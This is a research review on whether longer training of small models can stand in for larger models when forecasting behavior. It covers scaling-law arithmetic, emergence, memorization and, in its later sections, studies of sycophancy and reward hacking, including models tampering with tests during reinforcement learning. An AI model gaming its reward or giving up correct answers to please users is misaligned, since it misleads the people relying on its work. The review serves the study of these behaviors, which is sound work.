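$$\rho = \frac{\alpha A\,N^{-\alpha}}{\beta B\,D^{-\beta}}.$$

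The ratio $\rho$ changes with $N$ and $D$, but for any given $N$ and $D$ it is the same for flattery, arithmetic and grammar. With the constants of the Chinchilla law, $\rho$ is about 1.7 for a 1-billion-parameter model after 300 billion tokens, so 10% more parameters should change any score as much as 18% more text. For a 12-billion-parameter model after the same number of tokens, $\rho$ is about 0.7. If the assumption holds, a researcher can measure a score's slope against tokens in one run and multiply it by $\rho$ to get the slope against size.

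Because $\rho$ is positive, a behavior that increases with training must also increase with size. Quantization damage breaks this rule because it is smaller in larger models but grows when the learning rate decays, even though both changes lower the loss.

A more direct test is to fit $y = g(L) + \delta \log N$ to checkpoints from models of several sizes, using their measured losses. If loss is all that matters, $\delta$ should be zero. This test doesn't depend on the additive law, which is only approximately right, but $g$ has to be a flexible curve, because fitting a straight line to a curved relationship can create a false size effect. The losses must also be measured on the same held-out text, tokenized the same way. As with any effect of size, the precision of $\delta$ depends mainly on the number of training runs, so finding no effect among three models is weak evidence that there is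 none.

### The range of losses a small model can reach

Even if the assumption is exactly right, a small model's checkpoints cover a limited range of losses. As $D$ grows, the loss approaches $E + A/N^{\alpha}$ but never goes below it. The table shows, using the Chinchilla constants, which larger models a small one can match in loss if the larger models train on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model size | Loss after 300 billion tokens | Larger model with that loss | Lowest possible loss | Larger model with that loss |
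|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.60 | 0.9 billion | 2.35 | 2.7 billion |
| 1 billion | 2.30 | 3.6 billion | 2.04 | 21 billion |
| 7 billion | 2.12 | 11 billion | 1.87 | 190 billion |

A finished 1-billion-parameter Pythia model can therefore stand in for a model about four times its size. Trained on unlimited text, it could stand in for one at most about 20 times its size. Any claim about still larger models requires extrapolating $g$ to losses that none of the small model's checkpoints reach.

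Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, start from the same limit and ask what a small model fails to learn. They first analyze a simplified network trained on a mixture of tasks. The value of each feature is its task's frequency multiplied by how much the feature helps with that task. A network with room for $k$ features ends up with the $k$ most valuable, so rare and complicated tasks need a larger network. They also expect a network to learn features roughly in order from most to least valuable. If so, a large network early in training has learned about the same features as a small one late in training, which is close to what the loss-only assumption requires.

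They then trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of text. They added artificial tasks to the text at controlled rates, from about 1,000 examples per batch down to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarest tasks. They propose that this is due to interference, in which a small model learns a little from each rare example but updates from ordinary text undo this before the next example arrives, while a larger model retains some of it. Consistent with this, models learned a task less well when the same number of examples came in widely spaced groups.

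Training a small model for longer may therefore not help with rare material at all. But the experiment did not compare models of different sizes at equal loss, so it supports the limit on small models more than it tests the assumption.

### Models that matched at equal loss

The broadest early evidence for the assumption comes from Meta's OPT suite. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) tested 147 checkpoints of six models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They measured average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks, with two worked examples in each prompt. Models of different sizes mostly had similar accuracy when they had the same perplexity on held-out text. Larger models were more accurate after the same number of training tokens, but smaller models, apart from the very smallest, were more accurate for the same training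 compute.

The checkpoints also clarified what happens on six tasks where ability seems to appear suddenly. Only the largest finished models did well on these tasks, but accuracy rose gradually during training once perplexity fell below about 8 (a loss of 2.1). A gradual rise can look like a jump when a plot includes only six finished models.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. When they plotted scores against training loss, all three sizes fell on the same curve for each of 12 English and Chinese tests. They then trained 28 smaller models on 33 to 500 billion tokens, and the finished models of different sizes again largely shared a curve. Each of the 28 had a learning-rate schedule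 matched to its own training length, so unfinished schedules can't explain why these models agree.

On four of the tests, including school math problems and exam questions, every model scored at chance level until its loss fell to about 2.2. Based on this result, Du and colleagues revise a well-known definition from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They instead call an ability emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss do not.

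Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the threshold is real. Xia and colleagues point out that progress looks smooth with a finer measure, such as the perplexity of the correct answer. Du and colleagues object that the perplexity of the wrong answers falls at the same time, so a model can improve on this measure without getting any better at choosing. They still found a threshold when they measured the probability of the correct choice. Their objection seems right for multiple-choice tests. It matters for forecasting because all 28 of the smaller models stayed close to chance on these four tests, so any number of their checkpoints would have shown no sign of the later rise.

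The evidence has weaknesses. Both groups judged the overlap mainly from plots. Du and colleagues also reported correlations as strong as −0.99 between loss and score, but two quantities that drift throughout training will correlate strongly anyway. Xia and colleagues averaged over 74 tasks, and their curves for single tasks were much noisier. The data that Du and colleagues read off the figures of Meta's LLaMA paper also include one visible exception. Early in training, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss, possibly because of smoothing in the original plots.

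A different kind of test fits well with the assumption that longer training changes behavior as greater size does. *Retrieval Capabilities of Large Language Models Scale with Pretraining FLOPs* (2025) fine-tuned models to find relevant documents. A 125-million-parameter model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens did as well as a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 25 billion. By the Chinchilla law, their losses should be nearly equal, at 2.57 and 2.55. But on tasks that give worked examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter models always beat the 125-million ones. The limit on small models could also explain this, since a 3-billion model trained on 20 tokens per parameter should have a loss of 2.33, while a 125-million model can't get below 2.41 however long it trains.

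### Training tokens as a rival clock

To compare runs of different sizes, a researcher has to decide which checkpoints correspond to each other. Xia and Du and their colleagues match them by loss. Much of the work on Pythia matches them by training tokens, which is natural because all Pythia models processed the same text in the same order. The two methods pair different checkpoints. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) notes that models of six Pythia sizes are not matched in loss, compute or training progress at the same step.

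Research by Tigges and colleagues supports the token clock. They found that Pythia models learn simple tasks after similar numbers of tokens, and they also looked for the internal parts responsible. Induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, emerged in most models soon after 2 billion tokens. The parts that copy the correct name in the sentence about John and Mary emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens. The suggested explanation is that models learn the most frequently useful patterns first, and all Pythia models encounter each pattern equally often.

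Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024), in *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, found something similar when they tested whether models can repeat a list of nouns from earlier in a passage. In all the larger models, this ability began to develop after about 1 billion training tokens and leveled off at about 4 billion. In the models with 14 and 31 million parameters, it leveled off at about 20 billion.

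The loss clock makes a different prediction. If an ability appears at a fixed loss, and the 410-million-parameter model reaches that loss after 4 billion tokens, then according to the Chinchilla law the 12-billion model should reach it after 1.2 billion tokens and the 160-million model after 9.5 billion. The 14-million model should never acquire the ability, because its lowest possible loss is 3.2 and the required loss is 3.0. But the 14-million model learned to repeat nouns fairly well, and the 12-billion model learned no faster than other large ones. The law is unreliable this early in training and for models this small, so the exact numbers mean little, but the pattern looks much more like the token clock.

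Early in training, the loss falls quickly in every model, so it is hard to tell whether a behavior depends on the number of tokens seen or on the loss reached. A fourfold range such as 2 to 8 billion tokens is also wide enough to hide a moderate effect of loss. Researchers could help separate the two by finding the number of tokens, $D^*$, at which each model size, $N$, reaches a set score, and plotting $\log D^*$ against $\log N$. The line should be flat if the behavior depends on tokens, but slope downward if it depends on loss, with a slope that can be calculated from the measured loss curves. Researchers could also change how often a pattern appears in the training text. If frequency determines how quickly the model learns the pattern, doubling it should roughly halve the number of tokens needed, while the overall loss would hardly change.

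*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tested 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In every model, the predictions first resembled simple word frequencies, then the frequencies of word pairs, then those of longer sequences. This order would appear whether behavior tracked the number of training tokens or the loss, so it doesn't favor either explanation. By the end of training, the larger models had also moved further from the simplest statistics, so similar phases don't imply similar final behavior.

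### Tasks on which models get worse

Tasks where models get worse as their loss improves are a harder test of the loss-only assumption. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) tested eight Pythia sizes at eight checkpoints each, on 12 tasks already known to be harder for larger models. On five of them, accuracy fell during training, and it fell faster in the larger models. This is mostly the opposite of what might seem likely, which is that small models would run out of capacity and start to lose abilities late in training.

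Their regressions allow a rough check of the fixed ratio. All sizes had the same eight checkpoints, so dividing the test statistic for size by the one for tokens gives the ratio of the two standardized slopes. The table shows this ratio for the six tasks where size and tokens both had clear effects.

| Task | Effect of more size and more training | Size effect divided by token effect |
|---|---|---|
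| TruthfulQA, one correct answer (common misconceptions) | worse | 0.95 |
| TruthfulQA, several correct answers | worse | 1.03 |
| Memo Trap (ending a famous quote with a different word) | worse | 0.89 |
| Hindsight Neglect (judging a bet by its odds, not its result) | worse | 0.90 |
| Resisting Correction (copying a text without fixing its errors) | better | 0.91 |
| Pattern Match Suppression (breaking a repeated pattern) | worse | 0.33 |

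The Chinchilla law predicts a ratio of about 1.2 on this grid if accuracy changes linearly with loss, and about 1.05 if accuracy changes only once the loss is below 2.3. The falling learning rate probably lowers the ratio somewhat because it increases the apparent effect of tokens. Five of the six tasks are therefore close to what the assumption implies, and in all six, size and training act in the same direction. The exception is Pattern Match Suppression, where the ratio is between the loss clock's value of roughly 1 and the token clock's value of 0, so checkpoints would have greatly overstated the effect of size.

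The faster decline in larger models is also compatible with the assumption. If accuracy falls slowly at high losses and quickly at low ones, larger models decline faster simply because their losses are lower. However, the regressions treat 64 checkpoints from eight runs as independent, so their $p$-values are too small. Michaelov and Bergen also chose tasks on which larger models were known to do worse, and caution that the pattern may not hold for others.

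A small model's checkpoints can mislead even if they lie on the same curve as a large model's. On Resisting Correction, only the 12-billion-parameter model got worse, after having been among the best. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which tracked Anthropic models during training, reports several similar cases. On some tasks the small models steadily improved while the large ones declined, and in the largest model a trend could reverse more than once in a single run. If such a reversal begins at a loss the small models never reach, their checkpoints will show only the improvement. Neither paper plots these scores against loss, so it isn't clear whether models of different sizes would reverse at the same loss.

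Tigges and colleagues found that the 70-million-parameter Pythia model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects towards the end of training, while the larger models did not. According to the Chinchilla scaling law, the 12-billion-parameter model passes the small model's final loss after about 2.4 billion tokens, when it was probably still learning this skill. Comparing the two models at the same loss would then pair a declining model with an improving one. But the evidence for the decline is a single run of a very weak model, tested on 200 artificial sentences.

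### Differences that remain at equal loss

Xia and colleagues also looked for texts that small models predict better than large ones. Their first attempts failed because larger models assigned higher probabilities even to false answers and to texts with random words mixed in. They then generated texts with two OPT models. To pick each word, they subtracted the 30-billion-parameter model's probabilities from the 125-million-parameter model's, discarded the negative results, and chose from the remaining words. The resulting passages were mostly grammatical but made little sense.

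The 125-million-parameter model's perplexity on these passages fell throughout training. The larger models' perplexity ended up rising, although the 1.3-billion model's fell at first. When Xia and colleagues plotted the results against validation perplexity, the curves of different sizes still diverged, so models with the same overall loss made different predictions. A single curve that turns upward at a low loss, which the smallest model might never have reached, therefore can't fully explain the results. Because the method picked out texts on which the two models disagree most, the results show that differences exist but not how common they are.

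Ordinary skills also differ in how much they benefit from greater size versus longer training. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets and measured two kinds of skill on 19 datasets. For a given compute budget, the best models for knowledge questions were larger and trained on less text than the best models for code. If behavior depended only on loss, the model size with the lowest loss at that budget would be best for every skill that improves as loss falls.

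The amount of relevant training text explained some of this difference. Adding more code to the training text made larger models better for code, too. But knowledge still favored larger models when the shares of relevant text were comparable, at least at the smallest budget, the only one tested. The researchers suggest that facts are harder to compress than code and so take up more of a model's capacity.

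This implies that multiplying the token slope from checkpoints by $\rho$ would understate how much a larger model gains in knowledge and overstate how much it gains in coding. The error may be modest for models near the best size, where the exact split between parameters and text has little effect on performance. It should be larger for small models trained far beyond that point, as most small open models are. Using the loss on text related to the behavior, instead of the overall loss, might reduce the error.

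### Forecasting what a model memorizes

Developers want to know in advance whether a large model will memorize private information in its training text. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues tested whether smaller models or early checkpoints can be used to predict memorization in Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model. They counted a string as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens of its training text, reproduced the next 32 exactly.

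Recall is the share of the large model's memorized strings that the predictor also memorized. Precision is the share of the predictor's memorized strings that the large model also memorized. Recall matters more to a developer worried about private data, because a missed string may leak from the finished model.

| Predictor | Share of the 12-billion model's compute | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
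| Finished 70-million model | 0.6% | 20% | 96% |
| Finished 1.4-billion model | 12% | 55% | 93% |
| 12-billion model, 16% through its run | 16% | 50% | 92% |
| Finished 6.9-billion model | 58% | 80% | 88% |
| 12-billion model, 58% through its run | 58% | 71% | 91% |
| 12-billion model, 86% through its run | 86% | 92% | 94% |

Neither method achieved high recall with a modest amount of compute. The partly trained 12-billion-parameter model did no better than fully trained smaller models that used similar compute, even though it was the model whose behavior was being predicted. This comparison is approximate because the figures for its checkpoints cover only the text from the first 16% of training. An earlier draft of the paper reported much higher recall for checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code.

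The high precision makes the result less discouraging for trends. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of strings each predictor memorized as a fraction of the number the finished 12-billion-parameter model memorized. For the 70-million-parameter model this fraction is 21%, so its recall could not have been higher than 21%, and it reached 20%. The large model memorized nearly everything the small one did, so the small model failed as a predictor almost entirely because it memorized too little.

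The total amount memorized also follows a fairly regular trend. It rises from 21% of the finished 12-billion model's total at 70 million parameters to 43% at 410 million, 60% at 1.4 billion and 90% at 6.9 billion. The Chinchilla law gives nearly the same loss, about 2.26, for the finished 1.4-billion model and for the 12-billion model 16% of the way through training. The smaller model had memorized 60% of the finished 12-billion model's total, and the partly trained one 54%. A researcher could plausibly use such data to forecast how much a larger model will memorize, but not whether it will memorize a particular phone number.

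### Which behaviors suit the substitution

Longer training is most likely to substitute for greater size when the measure is an average score on common skills, such as multiple-choice accuracy over many tasks, and the models are compared at losses that both sizes reach. For simple patterns that occur constantly in the training text, matching checkpoints by training tokens is probably better than matching them by loss. Longer training is a poor substitute for size when a behavior depends on rare facts or appears only below some loss. It also can't be used to settle questions about single prompts or strings.

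For social behavior like flattery, there is little reason to assume in advance that models of different sizes will or won't behave alike at the same loss. A researcher with checkpoints from several model sizes can plot the behavior score against loss for each size and compare the curves where their losses overlap. If the curves agree there, the next step is to fit a curve to all but the largest model and use it to predict that model's score from its loss. If they disagree, the researcher has to estimate the effect of size by comparing models of different sizes.

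## Sycophancy, bias and other safety-relevant behavior across checkpoints

Most behaviors that worry safety researchers appear in assistants, which developers train in several stages. After pretraining, they usually train the model on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training). Many add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers have tracked behavior through all of these stages, but rarely in more than one training run of each model.

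### Behavior along reinforcement-learning runs

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) is an early example. It measured sycophancy and other behaviors by model size and by number of reinforcement-learning steps, in effect using training checkpoints as a second axis.

Later results on model size and training were more complicated. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that sycophancy increased with size in Google's PaLM models. Instruction tuning also increased it, but comparing a base model with its tuned version gives only two data points. The tuned 8-billion-parameter model repeated the user's opinion 26% more often than its base model. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues optimized answers against the model of human preferences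 that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. As the optimization got stronger, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, so a single sycophancy score can average over opposite trends.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, which developers train to predict which answers people prefer. Because human judgments were expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments. When they then trained a language model to maximize a proxy's score, the gold score rose at first and later fell, and they fitted a law to this pattern.

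They measured progress by the distance $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the model's current output probabilities and those it started with. The gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a height of $\beta d^*$. The peak's position is sensitive to the coefficients. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 3, for example, lowering $\beta$ by 10% moves the peak 40% further out.

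The checkpoints of each run determine the shape of its curve. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ could stay the same for all proxies, while $\beta$ changed smoothly with the proxy's size. Each proxy therefore contributes one $\beta$, again a summary of its run, to the trend across sizes. Gao and colleagues kept the language model and the amount of preference data fixed in this comparison, so neither can explain the trend. But the trend is over reward models, not over generations of assistants. They tried only two sizes of language model, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both.

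Using $d$ instead of training steps also avoids one problem with schedules. A penalty that slowed the model's movement from its starting point changed how soon the gold score leveled off, but not the score at a given distance. But distances aren't comparable between methods. Picking the best of many sampled answers reached its peak at a much shorter distance than reinforcement learning did.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. It had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about equally well, so the exact form remains uncertain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the number of preference comparisons, $M$. The achievable improvement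 grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Doubling the useful $K$ therefore takes about the square of the data, such as a million comparisons instead of a thousand. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. These experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they don't show how behavior develops during a training run.

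### When reward hacking begins

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the intended task, for instance by tampering with the tests that check a program. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when reward hacking takes over. They recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems, far more than is usual for a safety-relevant behavior, using 33 recipes and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model (0.6 and 4 billion parameters). They defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks.

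The onset depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem. It also varied a lot between repeats of the same recipe. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times with the 4-billion-parameter model, randomly split each recipe's runs into two groups of five, and compared the groups' median onsets. The medians differed by 23.5% on average. If onsets are roughly normally distributed, the standard deviation between runs is almost 40% of the typical onset. Using more checkpoints from one run can only make the estimate of that run's onset more precise, and doesn't show how much the onset varies between runs.

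They then tried to predict the onset for the larger model without training it. For each problem, their simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct attempt, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of attempts, then raises or lowers the probabilities using rules fitted to only ten real runs of the 0.6-billion model. For the 4-billion model, it needed only some attempts from before reinforcement learning, to set the starting probabilities. Its predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the correlation between predicted and actual rankings of the eight recipes was 0.85. These predictions were more accurate than estimates from five real runs of the target recipe, probably because the median of 100 simulated runs varies much less than the median of five real ones.

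This is the best evidence so far that step-by-step records from a small model can help predict a safety-relevant behavior in a larger one. The result held across recipes and seeds, and the learning rate changed only where Deng and colleagues intended it to. However, both sizes belong to one family, all the recipes drew on the same pool of problems, and two sizes can't establish a trend over model generations. The prediction also required the larger model's own starting behavior. A higher initial rate of hacking did not reliably mean an earlier onset, so extending a line from the first few checkpoints would not have worked.

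A flat curve can also be misleading. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models against graders with known biases, such as a preference for certain words or for answers that praise themselves. In the settings where hacking appeared, the biased reward kept rising while an unbiased one leveled off or fell, and the onset of hacking varied substantially. No hacking appeared in two settings. The paper's suggested explanation is that the exploitable behavior was rare there, so the model might have needed many more steps to discover it.

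Results from one model also may not hold for another model given the same training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the hacking rate on a set of programming problems rose from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after fine-tuning and reached 17% after reinforcement learning. With measurements at only three stages, these figures show the size of the change but not its timing.

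### Sycophancy during pretraining

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. The 741 checkpoints came from 30 lineages (paths from a base model to one released model) in 10 model families.

Each trial begins with a short first-person story, such as one about someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable", so every checkpoint has the same answers to defend. The user then states the opposite opinion, challenges the answer without giving an opinion, or makes a neutral remark. The neutral remark is necessary because models also abandon answers without any pressure. If $F$ is the probability of abandoning the first verdict $r$, capitulation to a stated opinion is

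$$C = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{r}\left[F(r,\text{opposing}) - F(r,\text{neutral})\right],$$

averaged over 240 stories.

In Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, $C$ rose from 0.24 at the end of the main pretraining to 0.59 after 2,000 steps (about 4 billion tokens) of mid-training. The probability that the model gave in to an opposing opinion rose from about 0.70 to 0.91, while the probability that it changed its answer after a neutral remark fell from 0.46 to about 0.32. So three fifths of the increase came from greater sensitivity to pressure, and two fifths came from the model keeping its answer more often when nobody objected. A test without the neutral remark would have found a much smaller change.

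Mid-training introduced text containing instructions, and it may also have begun a new part of the learning-rate schedule. The timing helps separate these two possible causes. The stage lasted about 47,700 steps, so a steady decay to zero would have lowered the learning rate by only 4% in the first 2,000. Unless the rate changed abruptly when the stage began, the new text is the more likely cause. Huang and Cai say that they locate such changes without isolating their causes.

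Other lineages developed differently. K2-Horizon, an open model with 3.7 billion parameters, already gave in to users at its first public checkpoint and showed no lasting trend over 53 checkpoints. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus model scored between 0.08 and 0.26 for 15 trillion tokens, then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 during supervised fine-tuning. Apertus's pretraining text also included instruction-like material, so such material doesn't always have the effect it seems to have had in Olmo 3.

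Sycophancy is present before post-training in most lineages, but its timing varies, so there is no common curve to extrapolate. Each pretraining curve also comes from a single run, and the published error bars account only for variation in the choice of stories. The 30 lineages are not independent, since some share a base model and 400 of the 741 checkpoints belong to OLMo models from one developer, Ai2. A general trend estimated by pooling all the checkpoints would therefore mostly reflect Ai2's training recipes.

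### Personas and gender bias

A behavior score can miss a trait that the model already represents internally. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* looked for internal representations of evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor. A trait's persona vector is the model's average internal activations when its writing shows the trait, minus the average when its writing shows the opposite. Adding the vector to the activations while the model writes should make the trait stronger.

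Using 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, the study found working vectors after 0.22% of pretraining, about 13 billion tokens in and roughly 1,100 steps after the learning-rate warm-up ended. These early vectors pointed in a rather different direction from the final ones (cosine similarity of about 0.3), but they still influenced the released assistant.

The true onset may be earlier, because extracting a vector requires coherent text from the model, and checkpoints that couldn't write it had to be left out. The share of attempts in which the model successfully played a character mostly rose through pretraining, but the effect of adding the vector at the same checkpoints did not follow it closely. A researcher who extrapolated from the share of successful attempts would expect the trait to grow steadily, even though adding its vector was already effective near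 the start.

The main findings recurred in Apertus, though its earliest public checkpoint comes after 1.4% of training, too late to test the 0.22% figure. Sycophantic answers became less evasive during pretraining in Olmo 3 but not in Apertus. With one run of each model, the difference could be due to the data, the training recipe or chance.

Van der Wal and colleagues tested for gender bias at 27 checkpoints from each of their 50 Pythia runs. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models began to learn grammatical gender agreement, and at about the same time shifted abruptly to a strong preference for male words. A third test, which compares stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped ones, showed a more gradual increase. The researchers plotted the median and the middle half of the seeds for each model size, so one unusual run doesn't explain the timing of the shift.

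The timing of the shift may still depend on Pythia's schedule, which is the same for every seed. The shift probably happened while the learning rate was warming up, so these runs can't show whether the models needed that many tokens or that learning rate. The five model sizes, the largest with 410 million parameters, also provide little evidence about bias in current assistants.

Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that unreliable tests explain the wide spread of bias scores between seeds. Comparing the seeds across late checkpoints could check this. If one seed scores high at nearly all of its late checkpoints, that run differs from the others on the test, even if the test is a poor measure of social bias. If the seeds' ranking keeps changing from one checkpoint to the next, the differences are mostly passing fluctuations. The checkpoints are public, so this comparison would take little work.

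### Training stages as different treatments

Each training stage has its own text, objective, length and learning-rate schedule, so the base model, fine-tuned model, preference-trained model and final release are the results of different treatments given in a fixed order. A slope drawn through them as if they were four points on a time axis has no clear meaning. It is more sensible to ask what each stage changed, and whether the change recurs when other developers apply a similar stage to other models.

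People often blame preference training for sycophancy, as in the title of *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). Sharma and colleagues found some support for this view when they analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the claim on SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, which Ai2 built on Meta's Llama 3.1. They first measured how often a model gives up a correct answer to a math or medical question under pressure. In a second test, they asked for the model's opinion after the user had described their own beliefs, so a score of 50% is neutral. In a third, they checked the model's personal advice for excessive validation, evasiveness and acceptance of the user's assumptions.

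| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers | SmolLM3, 3 billion | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | Olmo 3, 7 billion | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3, 8 billion | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Matching opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
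| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flattering advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, and left it unchanged or lower in the other five. The average change across all nine was only 0.3 points. The differences between base and fine-tuned models were much larger. After fine-tuning, the advice scores were 27 to 35 points higher than in the base models, while the first score was lower in all three. The advice scores rose under three recipes, which is better evidence than many checkpoints from a single recipe would be.

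Yang and colleagues emphasize that fine-tuned models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. That figure overstates the case. On the opinion test, Olmo 3's base model already had 88% of the later score, because the scale starts at zero and the neutral value is 50%. If we count only the points above 50%, the fine-tuned Tülu 3 had 83% of its later score. The fine-tuned Olmo 3 had 68% of its final score, because the last stage of training added 11.7 points. That stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, added 1.5 points in Tülu 3, so the large increase has been seen in only one model so far.

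Even the choice of stages affects the apparent trend. On the first test, Yang and colleagues found that SmolLM3's score fell from 65.9% for the base model to 24.5% after mid-training, then more than doubled during fine-tuning. Without the mid-training result, the model would seem to improve steadily from 65.9% to 42.6%.

The results also don't fully rule out preference training as a cause. Other companies' assistants wrote many of the example conversations used for fine-tuning. Those assistants had been through preference training themselves and may have passed on some of its effects.

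Measures of different things can also move in opposite directions at the same stage. In the persona study, preference training clearly reduced how much the sycophancy vector could influence Olmo 3, but in the table it slightly raised Olmo 3's score on every test. The results are compatible because the persona study measured how far an outside push moves the model, while the tests in the table measured how it behaves without one. Still, a trend in one is evidently a poor substitute for a trend in the other.

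Comparing several assistants made from one base model removes the influence of different pretraining runs. Ai2 released two main versions of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, one that answers directly and one that first writes out its reasoning. Huang and Cai found that post-training lowered capitulation in the first and raised it in the second, by about 0.15 or less. Across 29 lineages, the median size of the change from base to release, whether up or down, was 0.11. Post-training therefore does not shift sycophancy by a consistent amount that could be added to a curve from pretraining.

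The questions on which a model gives in to pressure are even harder to predict from its base. Huang and Cai first predicted each question's result from the model's behavior without pressure, then measured how much of the remaining error they could remove by using an earlier checkpoint. For Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model, the checkpoint after preference training removed 85%. Another assistant made from the same base removed 19%, and the base itself removed almost nothing. The choice of checkpoint therefore matters when selecting test questions. For the 70-billion version, 90% of the questions in the preference-stage checkpoint's most sensitive fifth were also in the final model's most sensitive fifth, compared with 50% for the other assistant and 20% by chance.

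Results from base models can also be misleading about how size affects sycophancy. Huang and Cai repeated their test with factual claims instead of moral stories. The table lists capitulation at two sizes for base models and the assistants made from them.

| Model | Smaller size | Larger size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base (8 and 70 billion) | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Tülu 3 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Meta's own assistant | 0.37 | 0.11 |
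| Hermes 3 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Olmo 3 base (7 and 32 billion) | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Olmo 3, direct answers | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Olmo 3, written reasoning | 0.56 | 0.25 |

The larger Llama base model is more sycophantic than the smaller one, but all three assistants made from it are less sycophantic than their smaller counterparts. In Olmo 3, size has a large effect on sycophancy in the assistants but almost none in the base models. A trend fitted to pretraining checkpoints can therefore have the wrong sign for released models, even with a perfect correction for the learning rate. These results come from only two pairs of pretraining runs, so they don't establish that larger assistants are generally less sycophantic.

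A similar difference appears across the four sizes of OLMo 2. Among the released assistants, the model's own opinion of a story influenced its second verdict more as model size increased. The base models showed no such trend, so checkpoints from before post-training could not have revealed it.

### Scores that depend on the test format

An early base model often ignores the question, asks more questions, or repeats itself, so researchers change the prompt, discard bad answers, or both. Yang and colleagues gave base models a plain question-and-answer prompt instead of the chat format used for later stages, so part of the change at fine-tuning may come from the prompt. They also removed incoherent answers from the base models' advice scores. This filtering can itself create a trend if a weak model answers coherently mainly on certain kinds of question. Scoring every checkpoint only on questions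 that all of them can answer would avoid this problem. Researchers should also report the share of discarded answers with the scores.

The test of whether a model gives up correct answers has a less obvious version of the problem. It counts only questions the model first answers correctly, so each checkpoint is tested on a different set, and a stronger model's set includes harder questions. Huang and Cai keep the questions the same by supplying the first answer, but defending a supplied answer may be a different behavior from defending one's own. They cite an unpublished study in which base models rarely abandoned their own correct answers under a simple challenge, though assistants did.

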